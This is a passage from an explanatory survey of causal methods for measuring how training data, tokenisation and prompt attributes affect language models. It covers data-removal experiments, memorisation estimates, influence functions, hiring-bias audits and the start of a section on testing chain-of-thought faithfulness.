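All other documents keep their original order, and the program restores the optimiser's state (the running averages it uses to set the size of each update). Nadkarni and colleagues applied the method to OLMo 2 models with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights, whose training data and checkpoints are public. They retrained the smaller model for 500 steps and the larger for 150.

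Unlike Speck and Shepard, they got different results when they repeated the same stretch of training on the same data. They attribute this to spreading the computation over many graphics processors. Because of this variation, they repeated both the original and the altered training three to five times.

The first case study used facts such as "The capital city of France is Paris". Nadkarni and colleagues selected between 62 and 367 facts that a model first got right at a given checkpoint and still got right later. In the stretch of training data before that checkpoint, they replaced every document that mentioned both the subject and the object (0.5–4.7% of documents). Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the score from always guessing the most common answer for each type of fact. Replacing every document that mentioned either the subject or the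 object removed the learning completely, but required replacing 17–44% of documents. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case.

They also moved documents that mentioned both terms to an earlier stretch of training. This made the model learn more of the facts early, but not all of them.

Several things could explain why models still learned so many items after the co-occurrences were removed. The retraining began after 1,500 to 3,000 steps on unaltered text, which may already have taught part of each fact. An item counts as learned when the right answer ranks first, so a model that already ranked it near the top might need only a little more general training. A model could also combine information from several documents, or learn from a document that uses another name for Paris.

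Co-occurrence searches also match irrelevant documents, since a page can mention Paris and France without identifying the capital. In a sample of matched documents from the case studies on facts and multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 judged that between 9.8% and 61.3% contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the dataset and search method. These percentages indicate how much irrelevant text the searches returned, but not how many relevant documents they missed.

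Nadkarni and colleagues also checked whether the replacement had an effect only because it removed a whole topic. They put in documents that expressed the same kind of relation between other pairs, such as another country and its capital. This had a similar effect to putting in unrelated documents, so the particular pair seems to matter.

**Gender bias.** The second study used sentences with two professions and a pronoun, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The model had to identify whom the pronoun referred to. Nadkarni and colleagues selected sentence pairs that a model answered correctly only when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. They then changed stereotypical pronouns to the other gender in training documents that mentioned those professions. This affected 4.5–12.1% of documents but at most 0.7% of tokens. In both models, the accuracy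 gap between stereotypical and non-stereotypical sentences shrank for both male- and female-stereotyped professions. It shrank more in the smaller model.

This is a much lighter edit than replacing documents, but the program swapped pronouns even when they referred to someone other than the person in the profession, so the effect might come partly from the overall balance of "he" and "she". The larger model's results also rest on only 29 and 18 sentence pairs.

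**Multiple-choice knowledge.** Exam questions often have no obvious pair of names to search for. For the third study, Nadkarni and colleagues therefore used two search methods to find the 1,000 most relevant documents for each question, then replaced those documents. BM25 looks for shared words, giving more weight to rare ones, while DPR compares vectors that represent meaning. The table shows percentage accuracy on the selected questions.

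| Model and test | Retrained on original data | BM25 documents replaced | DPR documents replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU (57 subjects) | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| 1B, OpenBookQA (science) | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 |
| 1B, SciQ (science) | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 |

Always picking the most common answer would score 25–28%, so here too the model learned much without the replaced documents. Adding relevant documents had the opposite effect. When BM25 was used to select them, the larger model's accuracy rose from 11.9% to 59.4% on SciQ questions it would otherwise have learned later.

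Nadkarni and colleagues selected questions the model had answered correctly, but its score still fell 10 to 22 points when it was retrained on unchanged data (the "original data" column). Without that control, they would have counted this loss as an effect of replacing documents. The advantage of BM25 over DPR is less certain. Both methods replaced up to 1,000 documents per question, but the BM25 documents took up about 60–80% more of the training text in every comparison. Some of BM25's larger drop may come from replacing more text.

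### Hubble: inserting texts at random

When researchers remove existing documents from a corpus, they can't control how often a fact appears or what surrounds it. *Hubble*, by Wei, Godbole and colleagues, inserts new texts instead. Its open models have about 1 or 8 billion weights and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Each combination of model size and token count has a standard model and a "perturbed" one, whose corpus also contains the inserted texts, including book passages, invented biographies, chats and test questions.

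Wei and colleagues randomly assigned texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for small collections. To keep these counts accurate, they first removed matching documents from the corpus, or dropped short texts that already occurred in it. All the copies made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger.

The texts assigned zero copies serve as a control group inside the same model. Random assignment also removes the correlation between frequency and simplicity that confounds studies of naturally repeated text. The standard model provides a second check, because it should show no differences between the groups.

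One test of memorisation is whether a model assigns a lower loss to an inserted text than to a text from the zero-copy group. The table gives the probability that it does for a random pair of passages from little-read books, where 0.5 is chance. All three models trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies | 8B perturbed | 1B perturbed | 8B standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.504 | 0.486 |
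| 16 | 0.732 | 0.552 | 0.495 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.730 | 0.540 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.545 |

The standard model had seen none of these passages, so its departures from 0.5 show how much the groups differ by chance. The larger perturbed model's 0.539 for one copy is no further from 0.5 than that. At 16 copies the effect is clear in the 8B model but still doubtful in the 1B model. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' general finding that larger models memorise after fewer repetitions.

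Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the inserted text less than models trained on 100 billion tokens, given the same number of copies. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and recommend larger corpora to reduce the risk from sensitive data. The comparison shows that training longer on more data reduces memorisation in their setting. But a larger corpus lowers the inserted text's share of the data, widens the gaps between copies and adds training steps, and the comparison does not show which of these is responsible.

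### Effects that depend on timing

Six more Hubble models, each with 1 billion weights, received the inserted texts during only one half or quarter of training. The model that received them only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training, while the one that received them only in the last quarter memorised more than the model that received them throughout. Scores at intermediate checkpoints rose while the texts were being inserted, then fell after the last insertion.

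This affects how we read the other two studies. Speck and Shepard inserted their passage after only 2% of training, so the model had plenty of time to forget it. The same passage in one of the last batches might have had a clear effect. Nadkarni and colleagues tested their models right after the altered stretch of training. They taught facts early that the original model learned by the next checkpoint anyway, so their experiment shows that documents changed *when* a model learned a fact, but not whether the finished model would have known more. Reports of an effect of training data should therefore state both when the model saw the data and when researchers tested it.

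### Costs, single runs and interference

Wei and colleagues used about 200,000 A100 GPU hours. Training one 8B model on 100 billion tokens took 7,620 of those hours, so they trained each configuration once. They randomly assigned many texts to each condition, which makes the averages within a model precise but doesn't show how much they would change with another seed. This uncertainty is a minor concern for the jump from 0.5 to 1.0 in the table, but a serious one for small differences between models.

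In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in a single training run to reduce the computation needed. They trained a model from the OLMo 2 family on 210 billion tokens and changed 1.8% of them. In one experiment, including test questions four times in the training data raised the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and including questions 144 times raised it by 19 points. The results agreed with five earlier studies that had used separate runs.

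Experiments can share a training run only if the outcome of each does not depend on which others are present, an assumption statisticians call no interference. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested this by briefly training a checkpoint on one experiment's data at a time, at high intensity, and measuring the outcomes of all ten experiments. They found no significant effects between experiments. The same test did detect effects between benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. Brief training can miss interactions that build up slowly, and the test was unsuitable for the experiment on verbatim memorisation.

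Hubble shows how interference can spoil even a randomised experiment. Wei and colleagues trained three extra models, each with only one type of insertion (copyright, privacy or test questions), and the results matched those of the combined model. Interference did occur within a test called ELLie, where many items share their first sentence and random assignment had put these items into different groups. The perturbed models correctly answered more than half of the supposedly unseen items (the zero-copy group), while the standard models got almost none right. Because the zero-copy group had received part of the treatment, Wei and colleagues ruled out ELLie for studying dilution.

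None of these experiments comes close to the scale of a commercial model. Hubble's larger corpus has 500 billion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, thirty times as many.

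## Estimates of training effects from a single run

Retraining a model on 15 trillion tokens to measure the effect of one paragraph is impractical. Economists have a similar problem with a minimum wage or a school reform, which a country introduces only once, so they have developed ways to find fair comparisons within that country's history. Two of these designs, difference-in-differences and regression discontinuity, also work on language models. A third approach, influence functions, comes from statistics and uses calculus to estimate the effect of removing a training example.

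### Difference-in-differences

Lesci and colleagues use the checkpoints of a single run to estimate memorisation, in the sense introduced earlier. Let Y_c(x; g) be the log-probability of text x at checkpoint c if the model trained on x at step g, and let g = ∞ mean that it never did. Estimating memorisation of one text would take strong assumptions, so the estimand is an average over all texts used at the same step:

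τ(g, c) = E[Y_c(x; g) − Y_c(x; ∞) | x used at step g]

Only the first term is observable. Held-out texts, which the model never trains on, can stand in for the second. The simplest estimate subtracts their average log-probability at checkpoint c from that of the trained texts. This works if the developer assigned texts to the two groups at random, but developers sometimes remove duplicates from the training set and not from the held-out set, or choose especially hard texts to hold out. Difference-in-differences allows for such gaps by also subtracting each group's score from just before step g:

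τ̂(g, c) = [Ȳ_c(trained) − Ȳ_{g−1}(trained)] − [Ȳ_c(held-out) − Ȳ_{g−1}(held-out)]

Suppose the average log-probability per token of some texts rises from −3.2 before the model trains on them to −2.7 afterwards. Part of this rise of 0.5 comes from the model getting better at language in general. If held-out texts rise from −3.2 to −3.0 over the same period, general improvement accounts for 0.2, and the difference-in-differences estimate of the effect of training on the texts is 0.3 nats per token. If the held-out texts were harder and rose from −3.4 to −3.2, this estimate would still be 0.3, but comparing the two groups only at the end would give 0.5.

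The estimate depends on two assumptions:

- **Parallel trends.** Without training on them, the trained texts would on average have improved by as much as the held-out texts did.
- **No anticipation.** Training on a text has no effect before it happens.

The no-anticipation assumption holds nearly automatically, since a batch cannot change the weights before the model is trained on it. If the corpus contains an earlier copy of the text, the starting score already includes some memorisation, and the estimate covers only the later exposure. Parallel trends is harder to guarantee. Held-out computer code would be a poor comparison for novels while the model was improving quickly at code. If the training data contained copies of the held-out texts, scores on those texts would also improve through memorisation, which would make the estimate too low.

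Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, whose developers published the training data and a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps. They scored about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 checkpoints, up to the end of the first pass through the data. They treated all texts used between two checkpoints as if training had used them at the same moment. The "immediate" effect of a text is therefore measured up to 1,000 steps after its use, when some of the effect may already have faded.

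Larger models memorised more and retained it longer. In the smallest model, no effect lasted beyond the first checkpoint after exposure. In the others, the effect shrank and then levelled off after about 25,000 steps. The pattern across training was similar enough between sizes that results from the 410-million-weight model predicted those from the 12-billion-weight model well.

The order of the data mattered too. Immediate effects were largest early in training and fell with the learning rate. By the end of the pass, however, many batches no longer had a detectable effect, and the most recent batches had the largest effects. Lesci and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate makes each update store more of the new text and overwrite more of the old. If a model should learn from a text without memorising it, they recommend placing that text early in training.

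The explanation is plausible, but the design does not test it. The learning rate fell as the models matured, so some other change in the model could be responsible instead. Separating these possibilities would take runs with different learning-rate schedules. The missing effects are also weaker evidence of forgetting than they look, because only 100 texts were sampled from each group of 1,000 batches.

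### Memorisation in newer models

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) provides a check that does not rely on parallel trends, because it compares an OLMo 2 training run that included certain documents with a control run. At the end of training, documents inserted early had almost as large an effect as documents inserted much later, at least over the first 90% of the run. Scores at intermediate checkpoints still showed forgetting, with each effect appearing after the exposure and then shrinking. The earliest documents kept only 21% of their peak effect, compared with 82% for the latest, so the early documents must have had much higher peaks. This agrees with the large early effects in Pythia. The true peaks were probably even higher, since the first measurement came about 500 steps late on average.

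The two studies agree less about the finished model, because the effect of recent text that Lesci and colleagues found is almost absent from most of the OLMo 2 run. The effect may be concentrated near the end of training. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* reports that text from the final "cooldown" phase of a 13-billion-weight OLMo 2 model was easier to extract than earlier text that the model had seen more often. Joshi and colleagues, however, cite evidence that models absorb text best 10–20% of the way through training and that memorisation rises again at the end.

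Extraction means giving a model the beginning of a training text and checking whether it continues the text word for word. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that OLMo 3's extraction rate was 0.2% for sequences that occurred once in the training data, 0.9% for those occurring two to nine times, and 2.8% for those occurring at least ten times. These figures don't isolate the effect of repetition, because frequently copied text may also be easier to predict. Lesci and colleagues point out that treating extraction as a measure of memorisation assumes the model could not have produced the text without training on it. That assumption is reasonable for a long, unusual passage but much less so for a short or formulaic one.

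Extraction and log-probability can move in different directions. Developers sometimes average the weights of several models to make a final one. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, averaging changed the loss in a way that suggested less overfitting, but text was often easier to extract from the averaged model than from any of the models that went into it.

### Regression discontinuity

Difference-in-differences needs a measurement from before the treatment, which doesn't exist for choices made before training starts, such as the tokeniser's vocabulary. A tokeniser with "hello" in its vocabulary encodes the word as one token, while a tokeniser without it may split the word into "he" and "llo". In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) estimate how much this difference changes the probability that a trained model gives to "hello".

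To estimate the effect of including a piece in the vocabulary, it is better to compare pieces just inside the cutoff with pieces just outside it than to compare all included pieces with all excluded ones, because the tokeniser selects pieces partly by how common they are. Byte-pair encoding, a widely used method, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new one. The developer decides in advance to stop after K merges, but running the program for longer shows which pieces would have come next. With a cutoff of 32,000, pieces 31,999 and 32,001 are probably very similar, but only the first is in the vocabulary.

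Let Y₁(v) be the log-probability of the characters in piece v, averaged over the contexts where they occur, if v is in the vocabulary, and Y₀(v) the same quantity if it is not. The estimand is the average effect at the cutoff:

ψ = E[Y₁(v) − Y₀(v) | rank of v = K]

To estimate it, Lesci and colleagues take about 5,000 pieces around the cutoff and fit

Y(v) = f(rank of v) + ψ·W(v) + error

where W(v) is 1 for pieces inside the vocabulary and 0 for those outside. The function f, a straight line in the main analysis, captures the gradual change with rank, so ψ is the jump at the cutoff. The key assumption is continuity: both average potential outcomes would change smoothly with rank as it passes K. A sudden change in some other property of the pieces at exactly that rank would violate it, but there is no obvious reason to expect one, since developers choose K for convenience.

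A perfect language model would show no jump, because it would give the characters their true probability however the tokeniser split them. An untrained model shows a very large jump, because it gives each token a probability of about 1/K, where K is the vocabulary size. A word split into two tokens therefore has a probability of about 1/K² instead of 1/K. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the difference in log probability is about 10.4 nats.

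Training reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In a model with 57 million weights (not counting those that store the token vectors), strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with an estimated −10.60 if they had been left out. Being a single token therefore raised a string's log-probability by 2.88 nats, making it more than 17 times as probable. With WordPiece, a tokeniser that selects pairs by how strongly they are associated, the difference was 2.51 nats. The effect was smaller in models with 340 and 850 million weights. In the larger one it was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7.

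The effect dropped sharply in the first 2,000 training steps and then slowly grew in the smallest model, even as the model improved overall. It was weaker with a vocabulary of 8,000 than with 32,000 or 128,000. Pieces near the smaller cutoff are more common, so the model may get enough training on them even when they are split.

Lesci and colleagues checked whether the result depended on how they fitted the line. The estimates were unstable for windows with fewer than 500 pieces but stable for windows with at least 1,000 pieces on each side. More flexible curves gave similar estimates. Both checks make it less likely that the jump comes from fitting a straight line to a curve, though neither can prove continuity.

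The estimate applies to the fairly rare pieces near the cutoff and may be wrong for a common word like "the". Lesci and colleagues think it may extend further because the fitted trend is almost flat, but a flat trend around rank 32,000 is weak evidence about rank 100. The effect was about the same in models with 340 million and 850 million weights, so it is unclear whether it would be smaller in much larger models. Outsiders cannot easily check, because developers rarely publish the list of pieces that just missed the cutoff. Lesci and colleagues had to train their own tokenisers and models.

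### Influence functions

Both designs above estimate averages over groups. Influence functions aim to estimate the effect of one training example on one output. Suppose training finds the weights θ\* that minimise the average loss over N examples:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Now reduce the weight of one example z by a small amount ε, so that training minimises J(θ) − εL(z, θ). Setting ε = 1/N removes z completely. At the new minimum θ_ε, the gradient is zero:

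∇J(θ_ε) − ε∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0

The gradient ∇J was also zero at θ\*. Close to θ\*, it is therefore approximately H(θ_ε − θ\*), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves in every direction. For small ε we can also evaluate ∇L at θ\* instead of θ_ε. Solving for the new weights and setting ε = 1/N gives

θ₋z ≈ θ\* + (1/N) H⁻¹∇L(z, θ\*)

Removing z thus moves the weights in a direction that makes the model worse at z, and moves them further where the loss is flat. The predicted change in the loss on a test text is

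(1/N) ∇L(z_test, θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*)

For example, a model might have one weight θ and loss ½(θ − x)², and be trained on the numbers 2, 4 and 9. The best θ is their mean, 5, and H is 1. The gradient for the third number is 5 − 9 = −4, so the formula predicts that removing it moves θ to 5 − 4/3, or about 3.67. The true answer is 3, the mean of 2 and 4. The predicted change is in the right direction but a third too small, because one of three examples is a large share of the data. With 1,000 examples, the predicted change would be only 0.1% too small.

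The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it and that H has an inverse. Language models generally satisfy none of these conditions. The Hessian is also far too big to compute, since a model with a billion weights would have one with 10¹⁸ entries. Practical methods therefore use approximations:

- **Damped Gauss–Newton.** This replaces H with a matrix G + λI. The Gauss–Newton matrix G leaves out the part of the Hessian that can curve downwards, and adding the constant λ along the diagonal ensures that an inverse exists. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses this version.
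- **K-FAC.** This treats each layer separately and builds its matrix from two much smaller ones that are cheap to invert.
- **Compressed gradients.** Random projection shortens every example's gradient so that a program can store it and reuse it for many questions. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, compress the gradients further and keep only the main directions of curvature. They applied the method to a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

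### Influence estimates against real retraining

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) removed a single random training example and retrained, repeating this 20 times for each network. The table shows how well influence estimates ranked the resulting changes in test loss for five image classifiers. The numbers are Spearman correlations, which are 1 if two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated.

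| Network | Retrained from the original starting weights | Retrained from the finished weights | Local adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 removals, chance alone can easily shift a correlation by 0.2. Even so, the first column shows no evidence that the estimates predicted the results of real retraining.

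The last column refers to what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the finished network and raises the loss on the chosen example, while penalizing changes to the network's other predictions and large moves from its current weights. They traced most of the mismatch between influence functions and retraining to three differences. Influence functions start from the finished weights, damping keeps the new weights close to them, and the network had not fully converged, so retraining also includes the effect of further training. Errors from the first-order approximation and the approximate matrix inverse were much smaller. The same was true of a small two-layer language model, where incomplete convergence contributed most.

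They conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the local adjustment, which is still useful for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. But a good match with that adjustment doesn't show what a model would have been like without a document.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) differentiates through the whole training run, so it does not need to assume that training reached a minimum. It gives every training example a weight wᵢ = 1, treats the run as a function f(w) of these weights, and computes the exact derivative by working backwards through every update. The predicted effect of removing a set of examples S is then −Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ over the examples in S. The method fixes the model's initial parameters and the data order, so the prediction is for this run rather than an average over possible runs.

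To test the method, they removed a random 1% of the data, retrained the model and compared the predicted and actual losses, repeating this many times with different random subsets. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97 for the instruction tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, where earlier methods did no better than guessing. For an image classifier, it was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. The predictions were less accurate when they removed as much as 20% of the data, because the effect of removing data is not linear over such a large change.

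This is by far the best agreement with retraining, but for one test output the method takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. A developer who only wanted to know the effect of one document could use less computation by retraining without it. MAGIC is worthwhile for studying many possible removals, because one calculation covers every training example. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed to study many outputs. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can calculate effects on a weighted combination of outputs, and a few well-chosen combinations give approximate results for all of them. The researchers tested this on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million weights.

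MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a slightly larger change in an example's weight should have a slightly larger effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand can fix this, but then the method can't estimate the effects of the data used in those steps. Speck and Shepard found that replacing one row early in training noticeably changed how the model's weights developed, so smoothness can't be assumed when training from scratch. The Gemma result comes from fine-tuning, where the weights change less.

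**Approximations that use less compute.** Li and colleagues directly measured the effects of removing single training examples, using 2,550 training runs of GPT-2 small. They tested 50 examples and averaged the effect of each removal over 50 seeds. Across 487 test texts, their method's estimates had a mean rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, compared with 0.36 for LoGRA, an earlier method that also compresses gradients. Remaining noise in the measured effects probably lowers both correlations, but we can still learn little about any individual example from estimates this imprecise.

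The rankings are more useful for finding groups of important examples. In a larger test, Li and colleagues removed the 128 highest-ranked blocks of text out of 232,585. This raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 0.87 on the chosen test text. Removing the 128 lowest-ranked blocks reduced perplexity by 0.07. There were only ten test texts, but the difference is large.

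Retraining was impractical at 70 billion weights, so the researchers used a weaker test called tail-patching, which trains the model for one more step on the highest-ranked examples and checks whether the target text becomes more probable. This is a real intervention, but it acts on the finished model rather than on the original training run. On a 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model, examples that looked relevant did not always have an effect. A method that retrieves texts that produce similar internal states got a higher relevance rating than LoGRA from a language model acting as judge (2.83 against 2.49 out of 5), but a much lower tail-patch score (0.14 against 0.55).

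In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find the training sentences that taught a model something specific. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or supported a certain fact. They kept the test items that the original model got right and the retrained model got wrong, and checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed group.

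The results varied widely. In the largest model, up to 86% of the top sentences had the right construction for phrases such as "there are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexives such as "himself". BM25, the word-matching search, scored 100% on reflexives. For facts, the best influence method reached 35% with one corpus and 26% with another. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three influence methods, and a version that ignored the Hessian was usually the worst. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also reports that BM25 did better than gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and worse on others.

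The low scores for facts may be partly unfair. A sentence counted as a hit only if it contained both names, such as Paris and France, but Sindlinger and colleagues had also removed sentences that mentioned only one of them when that name was not too common. Some of the sentences counted as misses were therefore part of the data whose removal made the model fail. Sentences with only one of the names made up 66% of K-FAC's top results for the Wikipedia model, so the definition of a hit matters. Sindlinger and colleagues also used one seed per model, so some facts may have been lost by chance rather than because of the missing data.

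### Whose effect each design measures

| Design | Effect of | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | Training on a text, on that text's log-probability | An average over texts used at the same stage of one run |
| Regression discontinuity | Including a word piece in the vocabulary, on the log-probability of its characters | An average over pieces near the cutoff in one model |
| Approximate influence functions | Removing one example, on any output | A local adjustment of one finished model |
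| MAGIC | Removing one or more examples, on any output | One run with a fixed seed and data order |

None of the four directly measures what happens across all the models that the same procedure could produce with different seeds. Averaging the estimates over several runs would do so. The 0.40 from Li and colleagues' single-removal test isn't comparable with the 0.97 from MAGIC, partly because Li and colleagues' test measures this kind of average and partly because the removals differ in size.

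The publisher who wants to know what a particular chatbot learned from a book could use difference-in-differences to estimate the average effect of training on the book over its passages. This requires checkpoints from before and after the model trained on the book, and passages from a similar unseen book for comparison. If the book is famous, the corpus probably also contains reviews and quotations. The model would then improve faster on the book's passages than on the comparison passages even without the full text, and the estimate would wrongly include that improvement in the book's effect.

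Regression discontinuity would help only if the book's inclusion had depended on a cutoff, such as a minimum quality score set by the developer. Comparing texts just above and just below the cutoff could then show the average effect of training on such texts. It would be of little use for estimating the effect of a book with a very high score.

Approximate influence functions could rank training passages by their apparent effect on an answer, but not reliably measure that effect. Ilyas and Engstrom found that earlier methods' predictions were not of the right order of magnitude. Repetition is a problem even for an exact calculation. If the corpus contains fifty copies of a passage, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, so each copy gets an influence close to zero. Removing all fifty could still make the model unable to recite the passage, and the sum of the fifty small influences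 would not predict that.

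## Experiments on prompts and on written reasoning

The designs in the last section need checkpoints, weights or control over training. Experiments on text need only a way to send a prompt and read the reply, so outsiders can run them on commercial models.

### The average effect of one attribute

Suppose an employer uses a model to screen job applications, and we want to know whether applicants' names affect the result. We write every application twice, changing only the name, and average the difference:

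τ = (1/n) Σ [Y(xᵢ, a₁) − Y(xᵢ, a₀)]

Here xᵢ is everything in the i-th application except the name, a₁ and a₀ are the two names, and Y is 1 if the model recommends an interview and 0 if not. If the model samples its answers, Y can be the probability of a "yes" or an average over several runs.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this experiment on fourteen models. They built 24,024 pairs of candidates for real US job postings. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. Its acceptance rate was therefore 2.12 percentage points higher for White-named candidates ((953 − 443)/24,024).

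None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and seven of these results remained significant after correction for fourteen tests. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between model generations and suspect that changes in later training caused it. But the comparison includes only one older model, and the newer models differ from it in much more than their later training.

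Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much smaller racial gaps. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the 95% interval for the gap stayed within half a point of zero. One of the five models, Qwen3.5-397B, had favoured Black names by 1.04 points in the other audit. Both results could be right, because the two audits used different names, applications and instructions, and Vohra and Ravikiran's result is an average over five models. But a single audit is weak evidence about how a model will treat applicants in another set-up.

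Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in the rankings, an effect comparable to or larger than that of any demographic difference signaled by their names. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions for a subset of applications, Black-named candidates appeared to do 0.32 points worse. However, the two groups in that subset had different applications, and the difference shrank to 0.01 points once the researchers accounted for this.

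An experiment that measures only a yes-or-no outcome can miss effects on wording. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines nearly a million model-written résumé summaries and attributes name-related bias mainly to how the summaries frame their evaluations.

### When an edit changes more than one thing

An experiment that changes the name on a résumé measures the effect of the name. Calling this "the effect of race" requires a further assumption, because a name may also suggest social class. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every edit to a prompt has this problem, because it combines a change in the attribute of interest with a particular change of wording. Statisticians call this a compound treatment.

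Yang and colleagues' main example uses 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer in 14.9% of cases, but paraphrasing one sentence changed it in 14.1%, so the first figure on its own is weak evidence of gender bias. They therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the tokens, since longer paraphrases changed more answers.

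They applied this comparison to an earlier study of 100 clinical cases, which had reported that two Llama models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all of them for colourful language in the smaller model. To check that the method could detect an effect, they swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The answer changed in 87% of cases for one model and 96% for the other.

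The study could have missed a modest gender effect because it used only 100 cases. Paraphrases can also change the medical meaning of a case, which makes the comparison too strict.

The paraphrase problem is most serious for measures that count changes in either direction. General sensitivity to wording should help White-named candidates about as often as it hurts them, so it mostly cancels out in a signed average such as the 2.12 points. Signed measures can also detect effects that rarely change the answer. When Yang and colleagues switched professional biographies from male to female, Qwen3-32B's log-odds for "professor" over "nurse" fell by about 0.5, but the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did.

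A signed average can still be misleading if a model responds unusually to a few names. Gao and colleagues accounted for several applications to the same posting, but not for the same names recurring across postings. Vohra and Ravikiran's statistical model did account for differences between names.

Attributes such as tone or helpfulness don't depend on a single word that can be swapped, so researchers often ask a language model to rewrite the text. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used this approach to study reward models, which score answers and help developers train chatbots. Their rewriter, GPT-4o, tended to correct typos even when told to change only the attribute, so comparing an original with its rewrite would mix the effect of the attribute with that of better spelling. They therefore had GPT-4o change the attribute and then change it back, and compared the two rewrites.

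To test the method, the researchers needed an attribute with a known effect. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score, and added typos only to the reviews that start with one. One of these reviews scored −7.6. Its first rewrite, which started with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6. The second rewrite started with a vowel again, still had no typos, and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −2.0 for starting with a vowel, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, 0. Over the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added.

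Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting works under two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add the same amount to the score whatever the attribute's value. If GPT-4o added exclamation marks when making a review positive but not when making it negative, their effect on the score would not cancel out. On real reward models, simply comparing long answers with short ones suggested a much larger effect of length than double rewriting did. Some of the apparent preference for long answers may therefore come from other differences between the answers.

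Researchers can also test a method on other data where the effect is known. Reber and colleagues mention CEBaB, a benchmark in which people rewrote restaurant reviews to change one aspect, such as the description of the ambience. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in their data. They estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller one included zero. The published effects they were trying to reproduce were no larger than 0.09, so this control supports the method only for larger disparities.

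### Editing the written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps look like the reasons for the answer. Researchers can change the steps to test whether they affect the answer.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four tests of whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Suppose a model works out 5! by writing 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 and then 120. The researchers could cut the reasoning off before 120, change 120 to 100, reword the steps, or replace them all with dots. If the model answers 100 after the planted mistake, its answer depends on the written steps.

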